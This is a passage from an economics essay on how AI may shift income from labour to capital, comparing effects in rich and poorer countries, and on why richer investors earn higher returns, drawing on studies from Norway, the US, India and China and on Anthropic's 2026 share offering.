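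*Getting Income Shares Right* (Gollin, 2002) showed that counting only employees' pay as labour income is misleading. On that measure, labour's share ranged from about 5% to about 80% of national income across countries. Gollin then used several methods to divide the mixed income of self-employed people between labour and capital. Under each method, labour's share was between 65% and 80% in most countries, and capital no longer appeared to take almost all income in poor countries.

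The table applies the methods to an invented economy. Out of every $100 of national income, employees earn $30, companies make $30 in profit, and the self-employed earn $40 in mixed income. Employees are 45% of the workforce.

| Treatment of mixed income | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| None of it is labour income | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| It splits as in the rest of the economy | 30 ÷ (100 − 40) | 50% |
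| The self-employed earn an employee's average wage | 30 ÷ 0.45 | 67% |
| All of it is labour income | (30 + 40) ÷ 100 | 70% |

None of the corrections is quite right. Treating all mixed income as labour income ignores what a farmer's land earns. Splitting it between labour and capital in the same proportions as the rest of the economy assumes that a food stall uses as much capital per worker as a mining company. The wage method assumes that street vendors earn as much as factory workers. If only 35% of workers in this economy were employees, that method would credit the self-employed with $56, although they earned only $40.

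The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) uses household surveys to estimate what self-employed people earn from their work, based on the pay of similar employees. It put the worldwide labour share at a little over 52% in 2024, about 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. This is below Gollin's range partly because the ILO divides by the whole of GDP, including sales taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners.

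The three corrections give capital shares that differ by up to 20 percentage points for the same economy. AI would probably change the share by a few points, so measurement error could easily hide the effect. Year-to-year changes are more reliable than levels if the method stays the same, but they can also mislead. If a supermarket chain puts a thousand shopkeepers out of business and hires half of them as cashiers, total employee pay rises and mixed income falls. The uncorrected labour share therefore rises, even though the shopkeepers are worse off.

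### Who gets the wages and who gets the profits

A higher capital share makes personal incomes more unequal only if the people who receive profits are richer than the people who lose wages. The Gini coefficient gives a simple rule for how much. Rank everyone by income from 0 (the poorest) to 1 (the richest). Each dollar counts towards the Gini with a weight of twice its owner's rank, minus one. Moving 1% of national income from people at rank *r* to people at rank *s* therefore changes the Gini by

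2 × (*s* − *r*) points

as long as the ranking itself stays the same. Taking the money from the median worker (0.5) and giving it to someone at the 95th percentile (0.95) adds 0.9 points. Taking it from a worker at the 85th percentile adds only 0.2.

If the richest tenth of a country receive all the profits and no wages, and everyone else lives on wages alone, each percentage point of national income that moves from wages to profits raises the Gini by one point on a 100-point scale. On an income ranking from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest), the owners' average rank is 0.95 and the workers' is 0.45, and the Gini rises by twice that gap for each point moved. If everyone gets the same mix of wages and profits, the shift leaves the Gini unchanged.

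Ranaldi and Milanovic (2022), in *Capitalist Systems and Income Inequality*, call this difference compositional inequality. Their index is 1 when the rich have only capital income and everyone else has only wages, and 0 when everyone has the same mix. They calculated it for 47 countries over about 25 years and found that countries with high compositional inequality usually also have high income inequality. Both tend to be high in Latin America. The Nordic countries are an exception, with high compositional inequality but fairly equal incomes. The index measures how sensitive a country's income inequality is to a rising capital share, while its present inequality also depends on how equal its wages are and how large its capital share already is.

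Comparisons of the mix of capital and labour income among rich and poor people rely on household surveys, which record the capital income of rich people badly and don't show who will own AI. A smallholder who farms her own land gets both kinds of income from the same plot, so in a country of smallholders, rich and poor may appear to have quite similar mixes. But she is unlikely to own part of a data centre. For AI, the relevant income ranks are those of the people who would receive the new profits and the people who would lose wages to them.

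In Trammell and Patel's example of full automation, the US income Gini rises by 33 points. If the capital share starts at 40% and rises to 100%, each point added to the capital share raises the Gini by roughly 0.55 points, a little over half the effect in the country where owners and workers are separate groups.

### How many jobs are at stake

According to World Bank figures published with *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, rich and poor countries differ greatly in the jobs that generative AI could replace, but only slightly in the jobs it could help with.

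| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs where AI could clearly raise productivity | 16.2% | 18.7% |

According to World Bank estimates, AI could help in 3.6 jobs for every one it puts at risk in developing countries, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. This is because most people in poorer countries do manual work. Björkegren's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* cites an estimate that managers, technicians and other professionals make up fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries but 41% in high-income ones.

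These percentages give a rough estimate of how much the capital share would rise. In the model by Moll and colleagues, it rises by the share of spending on tasks that machines take over. If labour receives 60% of income everywhere and jobs at risk pay average wages, automating all of them would move 8.5% of income from labour to capital in a high-income country (14.2% of 60%), but only 2.7% in a developing one. The rich-country figure happens to be almost the same as the rise in the American capital share between 1980 and 2014.

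The estimate for poorer countries depends heavily on how well the jobs at risk pay compared with the local average. A bank clerk in Lagos probably ranks much higher in the local pay distribution than a bank clerk in Toronto. If the jobs at risk pay twice the average in the poorer country, the shift doubles to 5.4% of income. But firms will not necessarily automate the jobs that AI could do. In a World Bank survey of formal businesses with more than five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about 20% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The World Bank also reports that firms in poorer countries lag furthest in sophisticated uses such as automating whole workflows, and that the main adopters are large firms.

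That survey leaves out the tiny businesses where most people work. When a self-employed accountant uses a chatbot to handle twice as many clients, no employer keeps the saving. Some of the gain goes to the clients through lower prices and some to the company that sells the chatbot. The rest goes to the accountant and is recorded in the statistics as mixed income.

How people use AI may also matter. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which analyses use of the company's Claude models, finds that use per person rises strongly with national income. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest. Even after adjusting for the kinds of task, people in low-use countries more often delegate whole tasks to the model, while people in high-use countries more often work through them with it. If firms in poorer countries start by delegating whole tasks, AI may replace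 more labour there than the job figures imply. But early users of a single product are a small and unusual group, and a person who delegates a task is not necessarily replacing a colleague.

### How much growth to expect

Capital income also depends on how much AI raises total output. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) built an IMF model of the world economy in which AI's effect on a country depends on how many of its industries do work that AI can help with, how well prepared it is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the data and technology. They found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it, because poor countries would still have fewer of the industries that benefit.

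Other studies also point to smaller gains from AI in poorer countries. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds that the industries that gain most rely on knowledge and skilled workers. Poorer countries have few such industries, which is the main reason the OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) expects them to gain less. In *AI Meets Trade*, a model of OECD and G20 economies, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, or roughly 1% to 10% over a decade. Countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit, because they can import cheaper goods and services from countries that adopt it quickly. That benefit comes through lower prices and creates no capital income at home.

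The growth estimates and the job figures can be combined in an example. Suppose both economies start with a national income of $100, of which owners get $40, and AI raises income by 9% in the rich country and 4% in the poorer one. These growth rates are invented, but their ratio is in line with the IMF model. Owners in the rich country then receive 48.5% of $109, or $12.90 more than before. Owners in the poorer country receive 42.7% of $104, or $4.40 more. Relative to the size of the economy, AI creates about a third as much new capital income in the poorer country, and some of that would go to foreign owners.

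### Robots that pull investment to rich countries

The calculation assumes that the poorer country keeps its existing capital. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It models AI as an improvement in "robots", a type of capital that can easily replace workers, and compares two countries that differ only in their general level of productivity. The more productive country pays higher wages, so its firms have already bought more robots.

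When robots improve, the country with more of them gains more. If robots earn 10% of income in the rich country and 2% in the poor one, making them 20% more productive adds about 2% to output in the rich country and 0.4% in the poor one before anyone invests more. The rich country also has more of the buildings and equipment that robots need. Investment there becomes more profitable, so investors who can move money across borders shift it from the poor country to the rich one. The poor country's GDP falls for a while as its factories wear out and are not replaced.

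Wealth inequality depends less on how the outflow of capital affects GDP than on who owns that capital. A local family that moves its savings from a textile mill in Addis Ababa to American shares earns the higher return abroad, which adds to the family's wealth but isn't counted in GDP. Mill workers who lose their jobs have no savings to move. A poor country could therefore become more unequal while AI creates hardly any capital income inside its borders. The outflow also raises the return on the capital that stays, since local investors will not accept less than they can get elsewhere.

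In an extended version of the model by Alonso and colleagues, robots replace only unskilled workers. A poor country that exports goods made by unskilled workers then has to lower its prices, because robots elsewhere can make the same goods. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, may fall permanently, and its GDP may fall with them.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) worry in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI will reduce the need for the labour and natural resources that poorer countries sell, and that a few dominant companies in rich countries will collect most of the profit. They warn in their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that labour-saving AI may undo what developing countries gained from globalisation.

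Suppose that sewing a shirt in Dhaka costs $3 in wages and $1 in shipping, and that a machine in Ohio can sew the same shirt for $6. The clothing company stays in Dhaka. If the machine's cost falls to $3, the company leaves unless wages in Dhaka fall to $2 a shirt. The workers lose either a third of their pay or all of it, even though no factory in Bangladesh has bought a robot. Measures of how many local jobs AI can do don't count this kind of loss.

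Service exports are at more immediate risk, because AI can already do much of the work. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* notes that many African governments have bet on remote office work, which pays two to four times as much as manufacturing. The call centre and outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks that countries can no longer grow by exporting these services, but that few could have followed India and the Philippines anyway.

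*What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the result depends on whose work AI replaces. Its model also has a rich North and a poor South that trade with each other, but AI replaces skilled workers, who are more common in the North. Skilled workers' pay falls everywhere and unskilled workers' pay rises because their work is now relatively scarce, so wages in the two regions converge. Incomes still diverge because the model assumes that the North owns 80% of AI and receives 80% of its profits. The South would have to own about two thirds of AI to keep the gap from growing.

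The forum post acknowledges that its model is crude. The model attributes all income differences between countries to education and leaves out investment, which drives the result of Alonso and colleagues. The post also notes that AI profits depend on market structure. If AI companies compete until prices fall to the cost of running the models, customers in both regions get the gains and there is little AI income to own. For the next few years, the forum post probably describes the direction of wages better than Alonso and colleagues' model does, since AI is much better at office work than at sewing or harvesting. Their model will become more relevant as robots improve.

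Both models compare steady states or one-time changes, but the pace of growth matters too. A model published by the funder Coefficient Giving assumes that poor countries adopt new technology a fixed number of years after rich ones. A country that is 20 years behind an economy growing at 2% a year has about two thirds of that economy's income. If growth in the leading economy speeds up to 10%, the same 20-year lag leaves the poorer country with about 15% of the leader's income in the long run, even though the poorer country may be growing faster than ever before.

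### The case for small AI

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its main argument is that developing countries can adapt existing models into cheap tools for local languages and problems, without building frontier models or large data centres. These tools, which it calls "small AI", can work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. They can give farmers weather forecasts and help nurses with diagnoses in places that have very few experts. AI is also spreading unusually fast. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

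So far, the evidence on jobs fits this view better than the divergence models. The World Bank reports that ChatGPT has displaced far fewer workers in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But these early results come from a period when most firms were only trying out chatbots, and growing sectors may be more likely to adopt new technology.

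Fast adoption does not guarantee that incomes catch up. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that a country's capacity to use new knowledge productively is what matters, and that a technology can spread everywhere without closing the productivity gap. Björkegren gives the example of smallholder farms, where millions of data scientists would probably not raise harvests much because farms are mostly held back by other things. AI systems also have difficulty helping clinics, shops and schools that keep no digital records. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, find that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

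Björkegren also questions the assumption that poor countries should prefer AI that assists workers to AI that replaces them. A tool that makes professionals more productive mostly benefits countries with professionals to use it. A system that designs a product and runs its advertising without supervision could help a small manufacturer that could never have afforded a designer. Few local workers would lose wages to this kind of automation, because nobody was doing the work before.

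Small AI may be good for growth and still create very little capital income. If a farmer uses a free phone service to decide when to plant and her harvest improves, statisticians record a rise in mixed income. Some of the gain may go to her landlord if she rents the land, but the service doesn't create a new class of AI owners in her country. If the World Bank is too hopeful and the tools don't help much, there will be little AI profit either. In both cases, current AI would create much less capital income in the poorest countries than in rich ones.

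AI could create more capital income under a strategy that several economists now recommend for a world with highly capable AI. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, expects growth based on cheap labour and exports to stop working and wants poor countries to acquire as many AI-driven machines as they can. Tadepalli likes this idea but points out that the income from self-driving tractors and warehouse robots would go to their owners. Textile factories paid much of their income to workers, which spread growth widely without much help from the tax system. A country that caught up by acquiring AI-driven machines could therefore have a much higher capital share of income than one that failed to catch up.

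### A smaller gain, more unequally divided

AI would probably raise income inequality less in the poorer country than in the rich one, because capital's share of income would rise less. In the rich country, an 8.5-point rise in the capital share adds about 4.7 points to the Gini, using the American figure of 0.55 Gini points for each point. In the poorer country, a 2.7-point rise adds 2.7 points even in the extreme case where all the profits go to the richest tenth and all the losses fall evenly on everyone else.

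If the jobs at risk pay twice the average, the capital share rises by 5.4 points. That may not reverse the ranking, because workers on twice the average wage are already near the top, perhaps around the 85th percentile. Moving their pay to the richest tenth, whose average rank is 0.95, adds only 0.2 Gini points for each point moved, or about 1.1 in total. The effect would be larger if clerks who lost their jobs took less skilled work and pushed down wages there. In rich countries, too, AI may take income from well-paid people, as Rockall and colleagues found for Britain, so the 4.7 may be too high and the poorer country's advantage smaller.

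The division matters much more for wealth, because the effect on concentration depends on how far the top group's share of the new income exceeds its share of existing wealth. Suppose the richest tenth own 60% of wealth in both countries, total wealth equals four years of national income, and households reinvest all of their new capital income. The table shows how much the new income adds each year to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the measure of concentration used for the three invented economies.

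| Economy | New capital income, % of initial national income | Part going to the top tenth | Added to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 12.9% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Poorer, somewhat more unequal division | 4.4% | 80% | 0.009 |
| Poorer, very unequal division | 4.4% | 90% | 0.014 |
| Poorer, very unequal division, half the income goes abroad | 2.2% | 90% | 0.007 |

A shock a third as large as the rich country's concentrates wealth just as fast if the top tenth receives 90% of the new income instead of 70%. Such a difference is plausible for AI companies and data centres in a country where few households own shares. But this holds only if the profits stay in the country. If half of them go to foreign owners, wealth concentrates among residents about half as fast as in the rich country.

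All of these figures are based on the small number of jobs that generative AI can take over in poorer countries today, and that number may grow. The World Bank says AI's future effects there depend on whether it learns to do manual tasks. Once machines can harvest, sew and drive cheaply enough, most workers in poor countries will be exposed. The capital share could then rise as much as in rich countries, or more, and a more unequal division of capital income would have its full effect.

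## Why richer investors earn higher returns

In the calculations so far, rich and ordinary households have different amounts of capital but earn the same return on each dollar. In practice, richer people tend to earn more per dollar, which makes wealth concentrate faster. Economists give four main reasons. Rich investors take more risk, and risky assets pay more on average. They spread their money across more companies, so one bankruptcy costs them little. They have better information, or pay someone who does. And they can buy into companies that are closed to small savers. The reason matters for AI because higher returns earned by taking more risk can turn into losses in a bad year, while those from exclusive access may not.

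### The size of the gap

In the Norwegian tax records, which gave an average return of 3.8%, Fagereng and colleagues found that people at the 90th percentile of net worth earned 18 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th. Taxes on wealth and capital income cut the gap to 10 points. The gap is so wide partly because roughly the poorest fifth of Norwegians owe more than they own, and interest payments push their returns far below zero. Among people with some wealth, the gap is much smaller. Xavier (2020), in *Wealth Inequality in the US*, reports a Norwegian return of 3.8% for the median person and about 5.7% at the 99th percentile.

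The United States has no comparable tax records on wealth, so Xavier used the Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviews American households every three years and deliberately includes many rich ones. For each type of asset, Xavier divided the income households reported by the asset's value and added an estimate of price gains. Between 1990 and 2019, households between the 20th and 40th percentiles of wealth earned 3.6% a year, while the richest 1% earned 8.3%. If both groups had reinvested everything for thirty years, a dollar would have grown to $2.90 in the poorer group and $10.90 in the richer one.

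Almost all of the increase in returns with wealth happens near the top. Average returns stay between 3.3% and 3.9% up to the 90th percentile, then rise to 5.1% just above it and 7.5% just below the top 1%. The American middle class therefore earns hardly higher returns than households with very little wealth.

Xavier also simulated an economy in which people differ in both their wages and their returns. The richest tenth ended up with 76% of wealth, the same as in the United States. When everyone earned the same return and only wages differed, the richest tenth held 36%. However, the simulation overstates the share held by the richest 1%, at 55% of wealth against 37% in the survey, so it probably exaggerates how large or how lasting the differences in returns are at the very top.

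### Taking more risk

Some types of asset pay much more than others. The table shows average yearly returns in the two countries. The years and methods differ, so rankings within each column are more meaningful than comparisons between columns.

| Type of asset | Norway, 2005–2015 | United States, 1990–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, bonds and similar | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Listed shares and other risky financial assets | 4.2% | 6.7% |
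| Housing | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Private businesses | 10.4% | 13.4% |

The richest 1% of Americans keep 64% of their assets in listed shares and private businesses, while homes make up between half and two thirds of what the middle class owns. Xavier calculated that if every household held the same mix of assets, the gap in returns between the top 1% and the 20th–40th percentiles would shrink from 4.7 percentage points to 2.2. If households kept their own mix but everyone earned the average return on each type of asset, the gap would shrink to 0.7. The two reductions add up to more than the whole gap because the effects overlap.

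Equal returns on each type of asset help poorer households so much because these households borrow to buy their homes. Suppose a family has a $100,000 house and a $75,000 mortgage. If the house earns 3% instead of 5%, the family earns $2,000 less a year, which is 8% of its net worth. Households in the middle borrow less. Equal returns would still leave them earning 2.3 percentage points less than the top 1%, because they own fewer shares and businesses.

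Fagereng and colleagues tested whether risk explains all of the difference in returns between richer and poorer investors. For a typical Norwegian, moving 30% of their assets from a bank account into listed shares went with a return about 1.9 percentage points higher. But among people whose returns were equally volatile, those who had started out richer still earned more. Some people also consistently earned more than others on bank deposits, which carry no risk because the Norwegian government insures them. Part of the reason is that banks pay higher rates on larger balances.

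A Swedish study by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, which Fagereng and colleagues discuss, concluded instead that higher returns among the rich are mostly a reward for risk. The studies disagree partly because they measure returns differently. The Swedish study used a standard pricing model to estimate what each portfolio should earn on average, so two people who own the same share are assigned the same return even if one bought it at the top of the market. The Norwegian study used what people actually earned, which includes the effects of timing and luck.

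Luck is a large part of the reason. In Norway, a person's wealth, age, education, mix of assets and other visible traits explain about a third of the variation in yearly returns. Allowing for lasting differences in returns between people raises this to a half. Bach and colleagues compared Swedish twins, assuming that twins are equally good investors. As Xavier reports, they attributed 77% of the variation in returns to passing luck, 16% to lasting differences between people, and 7% to the amount of wealth.

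Taking more risk can also lower returns. When Norwegian shares crashed in 2008 and 2011, richer people over part of the wealth distribution earned lower returns on their financial wealth than poorer people, who had their money in the bank. If the rich earn more from an AI boom only because they own more shares, they will also lose more if the boom ends in a crash.

### Volatility and compound growth

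Because volatility pulls the log return below the average return, two investors can choose equally good investments and still end up with very different amounts of money. A simple formula gives the approximate size of the difference:

log return ≈ average return − ½ × variance

where the variance is the volatility squared. It comes from the approximation ln(1 + *r*) ≈ *r* − ½*r*². Averaged over many years, the last term comes to about half the variance. Take an investment that returns 12% a year on average. With a volatility of 50%, the variance is 0.25, so growth is 12% − 12.5%, or about −0.5% a year. With a volatility of 25%, it is 12% − 3.1%, or about 8.9%.

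Investors usually reduce volatility without giving up average return by owning more companies, so that gains and losses specific to each company cancel out. In the table below, every share has an average return of 12% and a volatility of 50%, and the correlation between any two shares is 0.2. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any market.

| Shares held | Volatility | Compound growth per year | Typical value of $1,000 after ten years |
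|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5% | $950 |
| 2 | 39% | 4.5% | $1,570 |
| 4 | 32% | 7.0% | $2,010 |
| 16 | 25% | 8.9% | $2,430 |
| 29 | 24% | 9.2% | $2,500 |

The average amount is over $3,000 in every row, but most people with one share end up with far less because their average depends on a small chance of a huge gain. The first few extra shares help the most. Going from one share to four adds 7.5 points a year, while going from 16 to 29 adds only 0.3.

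### Small investors in India

In *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?*, Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish (2019) measured what this costs investors in India. They drew a random sample of 200,000 share accounts from the larger of the country's two securities depositories, which keep electronic records of share ownership, and followed the accounts monthly from March 2002 to May 2011. Over that period, the number of people with shares at the depository rose from 2.3 million to 6.3 million, and many of them were buying shares for the first time. Each month, the researchers sorted the accounts into ten groups by value.

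| Monthly figures | Smallest tenth of accounts | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Companies held, on average | 1.6 | 28.9 |
| Average return above Treasury bills | 2.99% | 1.70% |
| Volatility | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| Compound growth above Treasury bills | 0.72% | 1.10% |

The smallest accounts earned higher average returns than the largest, but their compound growth was lower because their returns were more volatile, at 82% a year against 38%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the square of the volatility. This formula fits the largest accounts almost exactly, since 1.70% a month minus half of 11% squared is 1.10%. For the smallest accounts it gives 0.2% a month, below the actual 0.72%. The formula assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve, so it underestimates growth for portfolios of one or two tiny companies, which occasionally make very large gains.

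The raw gap in compound growth between the largest and smallest accounts, 0.38 points a month, is well within the margin of error for nine years of Indian data. But the small accounts were also lucky, because they leaned towards small, cheap and volatile companies, which did far better in India in those years than they usually do. Campbell and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each kind of share had earned its long-run worldwide average. The largest accounts then outgrew the smallest by 2.15 points a month, or by 1.57 if nobody has any skill at picking shares. Both gaps are far outside the margin of error.

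Accounts became much more unequal between 2002 and 2011. The value at the 10th percentile fell from $71 to $60, while the value at the 90th rose from $7,274 to $19,258. Campbell and colleagues measured inequality by the variance of the logarithm of account value, which allowed them to separate the effects of returns and new deposits. Unequal returns explain 84% of the increase, and deposits and withdrawals explain 40%. These sum to more than 100% because the two effects tended to offset each other, which subtracts 23%, and the opening and closing of accounts subtracts another 1%.

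Luck accounts for 54% of the effect of returns, since people who own one or two companies get different returns even if they are equally good investors. The other 46% comes from larger accounts growing faster on average, mostly because they are better diversified. Among the largest 5% of accounts, though, risk and return hardly vary with size, so diversification doesn't explain why the gap between the rich and the very rich grows.

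The data cover only shares that people own directly. Indians also held between 6% and 19% of their shares through mutual funds and similar products, and most of their wealth was in assets other than shares. Among households that own shares, those with twice as much in their accounts have only about 11% more total wealth. Inequality in share accounts is therefore a weak guide to inequality in overall wealth.

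The result also doesn't by itself imply a rising top wealth share, because poor diversification doesn't make small investors poorer as a group. It makes them unequal among themselves and leaves the typical one poorer. For example, if 100 people each put $100 into a different company, and half of the companies gain 62% while the rest lose 38%, the group ends up with $11,200, the same as if everyone had bought a little of each. Since average returns in India were higher in the smallest accounts, the money in those accounts probably grew faster as a whole. The formula for the top share compares the total wealth of two groups, so it doesn't include lost compound growth among small savers. The top share rises only if the rich earn higher average returns or small investors lose money to them.

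### Better information and better timing

In China, small investors lost money to large ones. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) uses daily records of all roughly 40 million investor accounts on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Because the records are complete, every purchase has a matching sale, so the data show which groups gained at the expense of others.

The Shanghai index rose by more than 150% from July 2014 to June 2015, then fell by 40% before the end of the year. Someone who bought at the start and held until the end of the year made about 50%, while someone who bought at the peak lost 40%. Few people held their shares throughout, since households replaced their holdings about once every three weeks.

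An and colleagues compared each group's results with what it would have earned by keeping its initial shares. By this measure, the smallest 85% of accounts lost 250 billion yuan, or 28% of their initial holdings. The largest 0.5%, accounts worth more than 10 million yuan, gained 254 billion, or 31%. About 100 billion of the transfer came from moving in and out of the market as a whole. Nearly half of that was due to better timing by the large investors, and the rest to their larger average stake in a market that rose overall. The remaining 150 billion came from the choice of shares. Shares that large investors bought heavily did better the following week, while those that small investors bought heavily did worse.

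The largest 0.5% of Chinese accounts increased their share of household-owned stock from 26% to 32% in eighteen months, and trading gains account for 4 of those 6 percentage points. Those 4 points add about 0.20 to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), more than AI added over ten years in the hypothetical deep-market economy. This comparison overstates the Chinese effect because the Chinese figure covers only wealth held in stocks. The effect on total wealth would be much smaller.

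The transfer nearly disappears in a calm market. Over any eighteen months between January 2012 and June 2014, large investors gained only 1–3% of their initial holdings from it. An and colleagues suggest that booms magnify differences in skill and in access to cash. They can't fully separate the two, because an investor who buys after a crash may have made a good forecast or may simply be the only one with money left. They studied a single episode, but they point out that booms and crashes are much more common in developing economies than in rich ones, and that most people investing there are doing so for the first time. An AI boom that drew millions of new investors into a small stock market could therefore move a lot of money to the rich, even if the companies turned out to be worth what people had paid.

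Norwegian households also earned less than the market because they bought shares at high prices and sold them at low ones during the financial crisis. Between 2005 and 2015, their listed shares returned 5.4 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, compared with 11.2 points more for the market as a whole. Even with the same wealth and mix of assets, a university graduate in economics or business earned about 0.7 points a year more than someone with only secondary schooling, which adds a fifth or more to the wealth built by a lifetime of steady saving. Such advantages carry over only weakly to the next generation. If a parent's lasting return is one point above average, the child's is about 0.13 points above.

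### Companies that small savers cannot buy

Rich investors may have better access to private companies, an advantage that neither education nor a cheap index fund would give to others. Trammell and Patel argue that much of the wealth from AI is appearing in these companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. By their figures, private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They expect the shift to continue because a growing part of a company's value lies in unfinished technology, which is hard for outsiders to judge and loses value if the company explains it in public. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company, but small investors can't, so they will pay less for a share, which gives the company less reason to list.

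New firms also tend to grow fastest before they list, so founders, early employees and private investors collect most of the gain. Some of it reaches ordinary shareholders because listed companies own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could make it easier to value private companies and pool small savings, which would reduce richer investors' advantage.

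In the United States, start-ups generally raise money only from individuals whom the Securities and Exchange Commission counts as accredited investors, because selling to anyone else brings extra regulation. A couple qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $300,000 in each of the past two years. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that the amount these investors put into young companies rose from $0.4 billion in 2004 to $15 billion in 2022, or from 2% to 6% of all the money such companies raised. By the end of 2022 their investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have become in an index of large listed companies.

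Gocmen and colleagues then simulated how American wealth would have changed if rich investors' start-up investments had earned only the return of the NASDAQ 100, an index dominated by technology companies. The simulation suggests that the extra return on start-ups explains 26% of the growth in the top 0.5%'s share of wealth between 2010 and 2022.

The 26% is uncertain. In a July 2025 draft of the same paper, Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2025) put it at 14% for the same years. The extra return in their main data set, which comes from the company PitchBook, is about $160 billion, or roughly 0.1% of everything American households owned in 2022. This seems too little to explain a quarter of the increase, so the result must depend heavily on the next step, in which Gocmen and colleagues scale up the gains to match tax records. They also have to guess the amounts that many individual investors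 put in, and they value a company only when it raises new money.

Stronger evidence that growth in private wealth reinforces itself comes from a US tax change. After 2008 the government gradually abolished the tax on gains from certain small companies' shares. Companies that qualified became more likely to raise money from rich individuals, and more of them stayed private. The new investors pushed up the value of earlier investors' holdings, and the earlier investors responded by investing even more.

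Private markets are also spreading beyond start-ups. According to *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, private firms earned 16.5% of the profits from patented inventions in the United States in 1979 and 38.9% in 2015, while the top 1%'s share of wealth rose from 23.2% to 35.8%. The two series have a correlation of 90%, but almost any two series that rose steadily over those years would be highly correlated.

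Opening private markets to everyone might not help small savers much. *Democratizing Private Markets* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2026) models an economy in which ordinary investors can buy private companies as easily as institutions can. Ordinary investors' welfare barely improves, even when they pay no extra fees, because the private market is small compared with everything else they could own. Private companies get cheaper funding and grow, and the extra return on private investments shrinks. So wider access would narrow the gap in returns mainly by lowering what the rich earn.

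Access is also worth less to someone who can afford only one or two investments. The average return on private businesses in Norway was 10.4% a year, but the median was 0.5%. Gocmen and colleagues found that a few very large successes produced the high average return on American start-ups, and that the same people tended to do well year after year. A small saver who bought into one start-up would probably lose money, for the same reason that small Indian accounts grew slowly.

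### Anthropic's share offering and the fall in AI shares

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has decided to let ordinary people invest, although the argument about private markets predicts that they will be shut out of the leading AI companies. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned Nasdaq listing (Revell 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall 2026) described the offering as the first chance for individual investors to own frontier AI. Two days after the filing, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina 2026) reported that the company might reserve up to a fifth of the shares for individuals. A later report, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina 2026), said that Europeans could buy too.

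The offering weakens the claim that AI wealth will stay private, but its timing supports Trammell and Patel. Before it filed, Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). Investors who bought in at a hundredth of that valuation had multiplied their money many times over before ordinary savers could buy shares. For the public to do as well, the company would have to become worth tens of trillions of dollars.

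Anthropic is growing fast enough that large gains are still possible. On its offering page, it reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that pace it would take in $68 billion a year, and the private valuation was about 14 times that amount. Buyers at that price have already paid for a good deal of future growth.

Individuals would also own very little of the company. If a firm sold 5% of itself and reserved a fifth of that for individuals, they would own 1% between them. By mid-November investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, Dina reported, so many people would probably get fewer than they asked for. Similar rationing in India, where companies handed out new shares in small standard amounts, left many people with about $70 in a single company. Venema, Miley and Taulli (2026), in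 *Anthropic IPO*, expected the offering to be one of the largest ever, but its size doesn't reduce the risk of owning only one company.

AI shares then fell in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was selling its offering to investors. The largest owners lose the most when prices fall. In the invented deep-market economy, the rich keep half their wealth in AI-exposed assets and everyone else keeps a fifth. If those assets lose 20%, the rich lose 10% of their wealth and the others lose 4%. This lowers ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) by about 0.06, which cancels about four years of AI's effect on the top share.

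The measured wealth of investors in private companies would react more slowly. A private company that does not need money can wait for prices to recover before raising more, and its last valuation stands until then. Some of the private gains that Gocmen and colleagues count may likewise exist only on paper.

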